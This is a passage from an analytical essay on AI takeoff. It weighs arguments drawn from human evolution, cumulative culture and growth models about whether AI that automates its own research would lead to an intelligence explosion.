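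Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take the social view further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, arguing that each past "intelligence explosion" came from a new way of combining minds rather than from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew larger. Language later let people build on knowledge without each having to work it out again, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the whole economy, so Evans and colleagues consider the accounting system more intelligent than the scribe.

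Their short essay offers these examples without testing them, and the primate example doesn't fit well. The evidence for it is that primates with larger brains tend to live in larger groups, so their individual brains seem to have improved too. Hominin brains have also roughly tripled in size since *Australopithecus*. Writing is a better example because it spread among people whose brains were, if anything, smaller than their ancestors'.

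Evans and colleagues expect another intelligence explosion, but they think it will come from billions of people working with even larger numbers of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, rather than from a single machine that makes itself superintelligent. They also report that some AI models reason by simulating a debate between several points of view, and that encouraging this debate makes the models more accurate. If so, even one machine might gain some of the benefits of a group. But the simulated points of view would all come from the same training, so they might share the same mistakes.

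### What machines have and early humans lacked

A machine that matched humans would have several advantages over the people of 300,000 years ago. Today's AI researchers already have some of these advantages, so those would bring the machine level with the researchers but not ahead of them.

| | Early humans | Today's AI researchers | A human-level machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge to start from | No | Yes | Yes |
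| Ability to change the design of AI systems | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to change the design of their own minds | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Ability to copy a trained mind | No | Only an AI system's | Yes, including its own |
| Ability to think faster | No | No | Yes, with faster computers |

Chollet's example of the gifted person 10,000 years ago shows why written knowledge matters. For nearly all of human history, people had no writing and had to remember what they knew and teach it in person. As Evans and colleagues note, large language models train on the accumulated output of human culture. If early humans achieved so little because they lacked that culture, a machine that starts with it should do much better than they did, although the people working beside the machine have the same books.

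Early humans could choose partners and teach their children, but they could not change a brain, check whether it worked better, and undo the change if it didn't. Engineers can do this with AI systems. Nobody knows what most of the billions of numbers in a large neural network do, but engineers can still improve the network by changing how they train it and measuring the results. A machine with the same skills could use the same methods on its successor, though it would have no better access to the design than human engineers have.

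The biggest difference between a machine and a person would be that the machine can be copied. Yudkowsky points out that every newborn human has to start learning from scratch. Training a human researcher takes more than twenty years, and training a second one takes just as long. Bostrom and Hutter (2012, *Can Intelligence Explode?*) both expect copies of a machine to cost little beyond the hardware that runs them. According to Evans and colleagues, AI agents can already make copies of themselves, give each copy part of a task, and combine the results.

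### The fast-thinking dog

Speed is the most disputed advantage. Walsh argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He also cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said that processing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem. Human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, and Walsh doubts that a faster processor can replace them. Walsh adapted the dog example from Vinge, who used it to distinguish "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind that merely runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in other ways too. Vinge added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, a qualification that Walsh leaves out.

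The argument works for dogs because more time doesn't give a dog an ability it lacks. A human-level machine with a researcher's skills can already do research, and if it thought ten times as fast, it could do ten years' worth of thinking in one year. A fast-thinking researcher is therefore a better comparison than a fast-thinking dog. Walsh could still be right if going far beyond human intelligence requires ideas that no human mind could ever have. A human-level machine would then be in the dog's position, and speed wouldn't help. Nobody knows whether such ideas are required.

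Faster computers could also accelerate progress without making any machine more intelligent. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", in which computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers. If the designers are human-level machines running on the computers they design, the first doubling takes two years, but the next takes only one because the designers now think twice as fast. Growth is therefore hyperbolic, and speed would become infinite after four years if physics allowed it. This assumes that thinking is the only slow part of the work, but faster thinking would not shorten the time it takes to build a chip factory.

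Hutter explains why a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. If a simulated society and its whole environment ran twice as fast, its members would notice no difference. If only one mind ran faster, it could think longer about each thing it observed, but it would receive less new information for each hour of its own thinking. To a machine that thought ten times as fast as a person, a three-month experiment would seem to take two and a half years. It could plan or work on something else meanwhile, but more thought about the same data would probably stop helping at some point.

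### One machine or a million copies

Whether the argument from human history succeeds depends largely on how many machines there are and how fast they run. A single machine with no copies, exactly as good and as fast as one human AI researcher, would add 0.02 percent to the workforce of a company with 5,000 researchers. It would have better books and tools than early humans had, but its colleagues would have the same ones. AI would probably keep improving at about the same pace as before, so this machine would not be a tipping point.

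Even then, evolution's slow pace would give no reason to expect slow progress in AI. Engineers would still choose the changes, as they do today. AI has improved a great deal in ten years, while brain size took millions of years to double.

If the company can run a million copies of the machine at ten times human speed, the copies do ten million researcher-years of work in a year, as much as the company's 5,000 people would do in 2,000 years. The premise that the machines have no better means of improvement than humans had is then clearly false. No group of human researchers has ever been this large or been able to share everything its best member learned by copying that member.

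The copies would not make 2,000 years of progress in a year, though, because thinking is only part of research. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky suggests that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but still had to run their experiments on computers, progress might be only 50 times as fast. He also guesses that giving ordinary researchers computers 1,000 times as fast would make progress at most five times as fast. These guesses are not based on data, but they show why a huge increase in one resource can speed up research by much less.

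Large groups can also work together badly. Yudkowsky describes a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with help from four chess masters. He thinks they failed to combine their abilities because human speech is slow. Machines could exchange information much faster, but a million copies of one system might all miss the same idea. Hutter sees no clear evidence that decisions improve when more individuals take part. But he thinks a larger society could invent more in the same time, even if none of its members became more intelligent.

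A million copies would still do less thinking in a year than early humans did in total. If an average of one million people were alive during the last 300,000 years, they lived 300 billion person-years. The copies would need 30,000 years to match that. But hardly any of those people were trying to raise intelligence, and until very recently none could have tested a way to do it. They also lost much of what earlier generations had learned. The copies could put all their effort into one problem and keep every result.

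| Premise | One machine equal to one researcher | A million copies at ten times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution was slow because intelligence is hard to raise | Unproven | Unproven |
| Going well beyond human intelligence is at least as hard as reaching it | Possibly true | Possibly true, but far more effort goes into it |
| Humans have not quickly made themselves more intelligent | True of individuals, false of civilizations | True of individuals, false of civilizations |
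| The machine has no better means of improvement than humans had | False of early humans, roughly true of today's researchers | False |

Progress might still be slow with a million copies if the next improvements are very hard to find, or if the copies spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Someone who expects slow progress would have to argue from those obstacles rather than from human evolution, because humans have never been in a comparable position.

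The machine is equally intelligent in both cases, which differ mostly in how much each copy costs to run. If one copy needed an entire data centre, its owner would gain one very expensive researcher, but if it ran on one chip, a company with a million chips could have a million researchers as soon as the first one worked.

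## The opposing argument from the short step between ape and human

People who expect a tipping point draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. In the about seven million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, the human brain has become three or four times larger, but its basic layout has hardly changed. Yet humans now number about eight billion and have walked on the Moon, while wild chimpanzees survive only where people leave them enough forest. If a modest biological change made that much difference, a modest improvement to an AI system might make as much.

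Evolution took about 85 times as long to get from the first nervous systems to the common ancestor as it took to get from that ancestor to us. If engineers needed eighty years to build a machine as intelligent as an ape, and then progressed in the same proportion, they would reach the human level eleven months later. There is no good reason to expect exactly the same proportion, but the calculation shows how evolution can look slow in years and fast at the end. (Chimpanzees are our cousins, not our ancestors. The common ancestor left few fossils, so writers on both sides use chimpanzees as a substitute.)

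So far, this argument supports a jump in capability, but not a tipping point in the strict sense. No hominin redesigned its own brain, and the jump ended at the human level instead of starting there. A further argument about self-improvement would be required to show that human-level AI would be a tipping point.

### What brain growth suggests about returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats natural selection as an investment and asks how much extra intelligence it produced over time. If returns had diminished sharply, each advance should have taken much longer than the one before. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. In his illustrative figures, the earlier step took 3.2 million years and the later one took 1.8 million.

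Nobody can measure how much intelligence each step added, so Yudkowsky relies on evidence from brain size, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat. He thinks this evidence suggests steady or slightly accelerating progress. Brain size fits that description well, but hand-axes do not, because they stayed similar for a million and a half years.

Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking were of little use, later generations would keep the energy saving and have smaller brains. Hominin brains grew instead. He infers that better brain design made additional brain tissue more useful, and that greater intelligence kept leading to more surviving offspring. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource more efficient to use can lead people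 to use more of it.

The brain also grew only about fourfold from ape to human, which counts against the idea that every small gain in intelligence requires many times more hardware. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference lies in design, because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly when size is all that matters. Gingerich estimates that uninterrupted increases could have added a litre of brain in under 70 generations, which supports Yudkowsky's point about speed.

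The evidence is weaker for the recent past. Brains have probably shrunk since the late Palaeolithic, which by the same reasoning suggests that the returns on larger brains, or on being cleverer, had levelled off. Yudkowsky accepts that this is plausible. He also mentions that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which could have stopped brains from growing even if larger ones would have been much more intelligent. But Neanderthals may have had larger brains than living people, so that limit was probably not absolute.

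Selection pressure on intelligence may also have risen over time. Each step would then have needed more selection but no more years, so the diminishing returns wouldn't show in the dates. Yudkowsky thinks the pressure almost certainly did rise, because hominins increasingly competed through intelligence. But he argues that the gains from individual mutations can't have become very small. A mutation that gives its bearers a fraction s more offspring than average has a chance of about 2s of spreading to the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of size N. He gives the example of a 3 percent advantage in a population of 500,000. The figures below for weaker mutations come from the same formulas.

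| Advantage in offspring | Chance of spreading to everyone | Generations needed | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 219,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million |

If later improvements to the brain had brought only a hundredth of the advantage of earlier ones, almost all of them would have disappeared, and each one that survived would have taken about two million years to spread. Brain growth would have slowed drastically, but the fossils show that it sped up.

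This argument is stronger as a claim about offspring than as one about intelligence. Where hominins competed mainly with each other, being slightly cleverer than a rival could have brought many more children, just as a runner can win every race by a tenth of a second. Successive improvements in ability could then have become smaller and smaller while still bringing many more children. Yudkowsky concedes this for sexual selection, where everyone prefers the cleverest available partner, but it seems to apply to other kinds of rivalry too.

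Yudkowsky argues that a tipping point would come when a mind replaces natural selection as the source of improvement. Evolution acted on hominins from outside, and their growing intelligence did not make mutation and selection work any better. A machine that improves its own design can use each gain to look for the next one. He reasons that if roughly steady pressure from evolution produced steady gains, pressure that grows with intelligence should produce accelerating gains. He expects a self-improving machine either to get stuck early or to improve rapidly, with only a narrow range in between where it improves slowly without help.

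That conclusion assumes that the gains from AI research will not diminish, which cannot be tested with fossils. Another year of research might bring smaller gains than the last, even though the gains from another million years of selection did not diminish.

### From evolution's difficulties to those of engineers

Yudkowsky doubts that engineers would often struggle with steps that were easy for evolution. Engineers can imagine a complete design and correct it before they build anything, so he expects them to need less effort than evolution did at every stage, despite evolution's head start of hundreds of millions of years.

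Yudkowsky considers a scenario in which engineers take eighty years to build a machine with the intelligence of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*. This is logically possible even if they outdo evolution at both stages, because they might be far better than evolution at the first and only slightly better at the second. But he would be astonished if it happened. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure, so anyone who could build the shared part would already have done most of the work, and he compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake. Shulman and Bostrom inferred from the age of the Earth that there were few hard evolutionary steps after the two lineages split, which also makes it less likely that the last stage depended on extraordinary luck.

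Engineers have taken a different route, however. They built programs that write essays and computer code before anyone had built a machine with all the abilities of a mouse. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this. He wrote that if he learned the eighty-and-ninety-year scenario had come true, he would conclude that somebody had found a way to match the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like one. The order in which hominins gained their abilities is therefore a poor guide to which abilities current AI systems will gain easily next.

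### Evolution was not selecting for technology

In his 2018 essay on takeoff, Christiano explained the leap from ape to human by a change in what evolution was selecting for. How many offspring a chimpanzee leaves depends very little on making technology, doing science or adding to a culture. Simple changes could have made the ancestors of humans much better at these things, but selection would not have favoured them. Once these abilities began to matter for survival, evolution could improve them quickly.

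Suppose a car maker spends fifty years improving only the comfort of its cars, then starts working on speed to win a large racing prize. The cars will get much faster in a few years because the engineers have never tried the easy improvements. This sudden rise comes from the change in the company's aims, though someone who looked only at a graph of top speeds might think that speed has a natural threshold.

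Natural selection can't favour a skill for the help it will give distant descendants, and it acts mostly on individuals. A group gains enormously from shared knowledge, but a person who teaches others may have hardly any more children as a result. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they have a reason to look early for any simple change that would make a system far more useful. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise at an accelerating rate, but without a sudden leap.

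He also argues that a single leap is only limited evidence against smooth progress. Suppose progress in intelligence is naturally smooth, but evolution still had a 50 percent chance of producing an apparent leap because the traits it selected for changed. Then seeing a leap could at most double the odds in favour of the rival theory, even if that theory made a leap certain.

| Chance of an apparent leap if progress is naturally smooth | Belief in natural leaps before seeing the evidence | Highest justified belief afterwards |
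|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 33% |
| 25% | 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% | 83% |

The dispute therefore depends on how plausible the changing-selection explanation was initially. In 2021 Yudkowsky replied that theories of this kind, which explain away the few awkward facts available, often deserve a low initial probability. But changes in selection are familiar from cases such as the spread of milk digestion among dairying peoples, so one of the upper rows of the table seems more reasonable than the last.

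### Why other animals have so little culture

Richard Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, examined whether simple changes would have given other animals a richer culture. He divides the skills behind human intelligence into general ones such as memory and abstraction, social ones such as reading emotions, and cultural ones such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees are fairly good at the general and social skills but seriously lack the cultural ones. Their throat anatomy can't fully explain this, since parrots can pronounce words but have nothing like a simple language.

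Ngo gave three possible reasons and estimated how likely each was to be the most important. He called the figures very rough.

| Possible main reason | Ngo's estimate | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced cultural skills are not very useful without near-human general and social skills | 40% | An ability could suddenly become valuable once others are good enough |
| Evolution does not select for cultural skills directly, even where they would be useful | 45% | The human leap came from evolution's aims, as Christiano argues |
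| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve without those other skills | 15% | Developers could add an important ability quickly once its prerequisites exist |

The second reason fits Christiano's view best. A mutation for better speech may bring no benefit until others can understand the speaker. Listeners also have to trust speakers, and speakers who share useful knowledge need some return for it. But many animals help each other despite similar obstacles, often because helpful behaviour begins among relatives and spreads from there. The biologist Kevin Laland suggests that language began the same way. Ngo found it hard to see why evolution could overcome the obstacles to helping but not those to a simple culture. He still gave this reason the highest figure, because he could imagine people breeding chimpanzees for cultural skills and getting results within a few thousand years.

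To support the first reason, Ngo cites Lewis and Laland's work on how accurately animals copy skills. Suppose each learner has a 90 percent chance of learning a skill correctly and, if successful, passes it on to one other learner. The average number of individuals in the chain who have the skill, counting its inventor, is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With a 95 percent chance, the average is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

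| Chance that each learner copies correctly | Average length of the chain | Time it lasts, at 25 years per link |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 125 years |
| 90% | 10 | 250 years |
| 95% | 20 | 500 years |
| 99% | 100 | 2,500 years |

The small step from 90 to 95 percent halves the number of mistakes and so doubles the life of the skill. The effect is larger when people build on what they inherit. Suppose that in each generation there is a 5 percent chance that somebody improves the skill. If there is also a 10 percent chance of losing it, an improvement comes before the loss about one time in three. If the chance of losing it is 5 percent, an improvement comes first about half the time. The chance of ten improvements before the skill is lost is then about 1 in 59,000 in the first case and 1 in 1,000 in the second, so halving the errors makes a long tradition almost sixty times more likely.

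This rise is steep, but it is not yet a threshold. A true threshold appears if each skilled person teaches more than one learner on average. If the average is 1.08, then at 90 percent accuracy every 100 skilled people produce about 97 successors, and the skill slowly dies out. At 95 percent they produce about 103, and it spreads. After fifty generations, 100 skilled people have become about 24 at 90 percent accuracy and about 360 at 95 percent. Turing's atomic pile has the same kind of threshold.

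A commenter on Ngo's essay objected that skills differ in difficulty. Catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so as animals became better learners, fishing would pass the threshold for spreading long before house-building did. Each skill might spread suddenly while the total number of skills rose gradually. Ngo agreed that his argument wasn't conclusive, but replied that accurate copying matters more when some skills depend on others. A group that keeps forgetting how to make rope can't make much progress with nets or sails. The objection still means that there need not be a single sharp threshold, and the slow increase in the complexity of stone tools seems consistent with the objection.

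Machines are already past this threshold, because computers copy files almost perfectly. But the same arithmetic applies to a long task in which one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. An AI system that gets 99.5 percent of the steps right can on average complete twice as many steps before making a mistake as one that gets 99 percent right. A small improvement could therefore make a system useful for jobs it used to fail, without any sudden change in its design.

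### Could developers overlook something as important as culture?

Christiano also replies that developers, unlike evolution, will keep looking for whatever makes AI more useful. Ngo gave only a 30 percent chance that they would continually pursue every simple but powerful change. AI researchers, for example, largely dismissed neural networks, the method on which today's systems depend, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized early versions in their book *Perceptrons*. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen a culture would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from one.

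He gives several reasons why such an oversight could have larger effects in AI than in other technologies. Computing power keeps growing while researchers are missing the idea, so if the idea multiplies what they can do with that power, finding it ten years late produces a much bigger jump than finding it immediately. Researchers also understand the inner workings of neural networks far less well than engineers understand those of engines, so they may not notice what is missing.

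His best reason is that developers may want a generally useful system but be unable to describe one precisely enough to train it directly. In that case, they train it on something easier to measure and hope that wider abilities follow. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-3, which learned to predict the next word in a text. Developers in this position resemble evolution more than Christiano allows, because they select for one thing and get another as a by-product.

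Ngo gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would have made animals much better at culture. If that were independent of his 30 percent figure for developers, there would be only a 15 percent chance that both parts of Christiano's reply hold. A commenter asked why Ngo had then moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo answered that each further level of detail made him less sure that he was asking the right questions. His doubt seems fair, since other commenters disagreed about whether a "yes" to the question about animals supported Christiano or Yudkowsky.

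Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended Christiano in the same discussion. He compared evolution to a physicist who studies a great deal of physics and then needs abstract algebra for a new problem. The physicist learns algebra much faster than a beginner would, so their progress looks like a leap on a graph of ability in algebra. But it would be odd to say that the physicist had overlooked algebra for years, because they were trying to learn physics. In the same way, evolution was selecting for offspring, not for culture.

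Shah therefore thought that the smoothness of progress depends on what a process selects for, not how clever the process is. Even if developers searched as blindly as evolution, he would expect fairly smooth progress as long as they kept judging their systems by usefulness. He also thought that monkeys bred for signs of culture and intelligence would approach civilization more smoothly than our ancestors did. Ngo leaned slightly the other way, replying that culture eventually did bring humans many more offspring, so one can equally well describe evolution as a poor optimizer for number of offspring.

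Shah's argument is more convincing for the industry as a whole. Companies constantly compare their systems with their competitors', and customers soon notice which ones are more useful. Ngo's point about training is harder to answer. A company can test for usefulness only after training has produced an ability, and that ability may have appeared all at once.

### Yudkowsky's answer to Christiano

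In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section. He agreed that progress should look at least somewhat different when people select for general ability on purpose, but he thought Christiano was ignoring what we can learn about intelligence from the human case. Evolution selected hominins for making hand-axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains turned out to be able to design nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky argued that since evolution got there by adding relatively few genes to an ape, some small changes in the design of a mind must open up a very wide range of abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

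He also rejected the idea that a nearly complete technology has nearly the same effect as a complete one. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95 percent of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10 percent of humanity's effect on the world. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not merely slower versions of the aeroplane that finally worked. No earlier digital currency with most of Bitcoin's ideas handled even a tenth as many transactions. He thought Christiano had shown only that the next case might differ from the last, and had given no positive reason to expect smooth progress.

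The examples show that a small technical difference can have a large effect, but they were easy to choose in hindsight. Christiano can reply that people rarely invest heavily in a prototype that doesn't fly, whereas companies already spend enormous sums on imperfect AI because it is useful. In the discussion that followed, he said the important question is whether people build the first version of a technology before or after it would have a huge effect. If they build it before, its importance can grow as they improve it.

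Yudkowsky thought OpenAI's Codex had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano called it a much better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful, and he expected a series of slightly better coding assistants to follow. Coding systems did improve over several years before they wrote most of the code at leading AI companies, which is closer to what Christiano expected. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky's main prediction was about what happens once a system has general ability, and he accepted that weaker systems might come first.

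Christiano also allowed for a sudden takeoff in one case, where people refused to use capable AI systems for AI research and then one day changed their minds. Ngo points out that even Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than mainstream forecasts, so both men expect a takeoff that most people would call fast.

### A gain that comes only once

People often imagine that AI will stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees, which the philosopher Magnus Vinding has called a "deceptive analogy". He argues that humans gained their great advantage by going from practically no cumulative culture to having one, which a species can do only once. A machine might know more than people or think faster, but it could not repeat that step, because the world already has language and culture.

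Comparisons between apes and children support part of this. Young children and chimpanzees do about equally well on many tests of understanding how physical objects behave, but the children are much better at learning from others. For most of the past 100,000 years, people with brains like ours had no science and only simple technology. The gap between a chimpanzee and an astronaut therefore includes the work of thousands of generations, most of which has nothing to do with the difference between their brains.

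The best reply is that culture and individual intelligence depend on each other. Yudkowsky doubts that chimpanzees would understand linear algebra even after a million years with their brains connected so that they could pass skills directly to one another. Young children are a misleading comparison because their brains will keep growing for years. Chimpanzees raised among humans have access to human culture too, but they don't learn engineering.

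Yudkowsky is willing to believe that hominins crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, but he asks why people should already have received nearly all the benefit of crossing it. A thousand copies of Einstein who could transfer complete skills to one another would share knowledge far better than people do. Humans might be 1 percent of the way past the threshold, with most of the gains still to come.

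He then raises the strongest objection to his own suggestion, which is that going from no shared knowledge to a little may bring a far larger gain than going from a little to almost perfect sharing, just as the first road to an isolated village changes more than a second lane. But the printing press only made an existing kind of sharing cheaper, and the gains that followed it seem larger than those from writing. This comparison is suggestive at best, because population, trade and science were all growing at the same time.

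Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, developed the idea of a one-time gain in 2023. He argues that evolution could keep very little of what animals learned. Someone who learned one new thing in every waking hour for forty years would learn more than 200,000 things. Without culture, nearly all of that would die with the person, and the next generation would inherit only genes. Hominins had been learning all along, but culture kept most of what they learned from being lost, so knowledge could suddenly accumulate much faster than genes could change.

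AI developers have never wasted learning on this scale. They save what a trained network has learned and can copy it. Modern language models also train on human text from the start, so they benefit from culture long before they reach human level. Pope concludes that the human leap gives no reason to expect a similar one in AI.

Farming is a problem for the simplest version of this account. People had cumulative culture long before they began to farm, and then progress sped up again without any obvious change in their brains. One of Pope's readers took this second acceleration as a sign that something about human intelligence in general leads to repeated leaps. A more ordinary explanation is that farming supported larger and denser populations, in which ideas spread more easily and fewer were lost. Even so, humans made more than one such gain, and AI systems could make some of their own, for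 example by learning continuously while they work and sharing every lesson with all their copies.

Pope's reasoning also has a limit near the human level, because human text can teach machines only what people already know. Until machines contribute much to research, they depend mostly on people for new knowledge. Once they do, they can also learn from their own discoveries. Pope accepted that AI systems might speed up progress by helping with AI research. His argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who expects a leap in AI merely because apes became human, but it doesn't count against a tipping point that begins when machines take over the research.

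## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

When machines do the research that improves them, each gain makes them better researchers but also uses up one of the easier discoveries. Progress speeds up if their research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining discoveries, and slows down if the difficulty grows faster.

Chalmers's 2010 argument depends on a premise about this balance, which he called the proportionality thesis. He proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people design a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is right, that machine can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and intelligence doubles about every seven rounds. The thesis doesn't specify how long a round takes.

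Chalmers offered little evidence for this thesis. He wrote that Turing was only somewhat better at designing machines than an average person, yet Turing's work led to the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) objects that one example from the earliest days of computing can't show that large gains will continue for many rounds, because nobody had yet used up the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers can avoid this second objection by stating the thesis only in terms of design ability, but he would still need evidence that the gains don't shrink.

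### Optimization power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave each side of the balance a name. Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of optimization power it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The speed of improvement is then

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

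Suppose a machine does its own design work, and doubling its intelligence doubles its optimization power. If recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom got hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. As Thorstad describes the result, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

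Under Bostrom's assumption, every doubling takes the same amount of design work. Going from 100 to 200 means adding a hundred times as many units as going from 1 to 2, but each unit takes a hundredth of the effort. Even this is optimistic. Bostrom supported it by supposing that computing capacity had doubled about every eighteen months under roughly constant design effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Nicholas Bloom and fellow economists found that keeping up the same pace of improvement in semiconductors took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

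Bostrom also listed ways in which a machine might improve quickly, such as learning from a much larger library, running on more hardware, or benefiting from one clever software insight. Thorstad finds the library and the hardware plausible as sources of early gains, but not of a long series of them. He sees no evidence that a single insight would be enough. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, he says, and it has taken us only so far. (No single person has read it all, which a machine could do.)

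### A model of the feedback loop

The economist Charles Jones introduced a model of technological progress in 1995 that makes this balance precise, and researchers have since applied it to AI. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much work it can do with a given amount of computing power, and let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of A = c × E^a × A^(−b)

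where c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, while a lower value means that they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing a by b gives r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles.

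While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire researchers and buy equipment. Once AI does the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(a−b), so it rises as the software improves if a is larger than b, that is, if r is above 1.

The table shows three cases in which a = 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

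| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | 1.41 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Research done per month, compared with the doubling before | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Time needed, compared with the doubling before | 0.71 times | the same | 2 times |
| Months to reach 2 times the starting level | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Months to reach 8 times | 13.2 | 18 | 42 |
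| Months to reach 32 times | 16.9 | 30 | 186 |
| Months to reach 1,024 times | 19.8 | 60 | 6,138 |

When r = 2, successive doublings take 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 months and so on, so infinitely many fit into 6/(1 − 0.707) = 20.5 months. When r = 1, growth is exponential. When r = 0.5, a thousandfold improvement takes more than 500 years.

In all three cases, each doubling takes more work than the last, even where progress speeds up. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also argues that improvements in technology in general can take more and more work yet arrive sooner, because more contributors work at once and share what they have learned. Evidence that AI research is getting harder therefore doesn't show that progress will slow down.

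The value of a affects how quickly progress accelerates. If a is 0.5 and r is still 2, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take about 38 months instead of 20.5.

When r = 0.5, the software keeps improving by the same amount every six months, going from 1 to 2, 3 and 4. Walsh's series, in which each gain is half the previous one, is more pessimistic because it has a ceiling. No positive value of r produces a ceiling, since enough work always brings another doubling.

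Walsh's series better describes a component that is already close to perfect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), led by an economist at the AI testing organization METR, gives the example of a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50 percent of the highest possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double.

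### What ends an explosion

Physical limits, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, would stop growth in the r = 2 case before 20.5 months. Ord says he isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to follow such a curve to the end. The model only has to hold for part of the curve, which could still include many doublings.

Ord adds a limit that the equation leaves out. Improvements arrive in rounds, because each new system takes time to design, train and test, and he calls the length of a round the generation time. A system could become infinitely capable by a certain date only by completing infinitely many rounds before then, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero. If every round takes at least a week, capability is still finite at any given date.

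Finite growth can still be extremely fast. Ord considers a process in which each round adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. At three months per round, these five rounds would take fifteen months. The generation time therefore rules out infinite capability, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion unless the gains per round are also small.

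### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past progress. If software improves at a steady rate while ideas get harder to find, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. In that case, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used historical estimates for software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues cite their work as evidence that software progress does not accelerate by itself while the number of researchers is fixed. It would accelerate only if AI added to the research effort.

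Cunningham and colleagues also estimate r themselves. As training methods improved, the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability fell by about two-thirds a year, so software efficiency tripled each year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the total number of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. The paper treats research effort as tripling each year too, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, which is the boundary between speeding up and fading.

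This estimate is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates of software progress, and the same calculation gives a different r for each.

| What the estimate measures | Yearly improvement | r, if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the estimate used above | 3 times | 1.0 |
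| All stages of development | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, a higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

We should expect an explosion once AI does the research if the bottom row is right, but fading progress if the top row is. Research effort is also hard to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If such work already makes up much of the total, research effort has recently been more than tripling each year. In that case, r is lower than the table suggests unless software progress has also sped up.

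The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of this progress comes from better training data rather than better methods. Filtering bad text out of a training set helps only once, so such gains wouldn't continue at the same rate, although AI systems might help produce new data.

### Computing power for experiments

The model assumes that research effort doubles when AI software becomes twice as efficient. But AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. About 90 percent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides the final training runs of its products. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but the number of chips for experiments stays the same, the extra researchers may have to wait for computing power.

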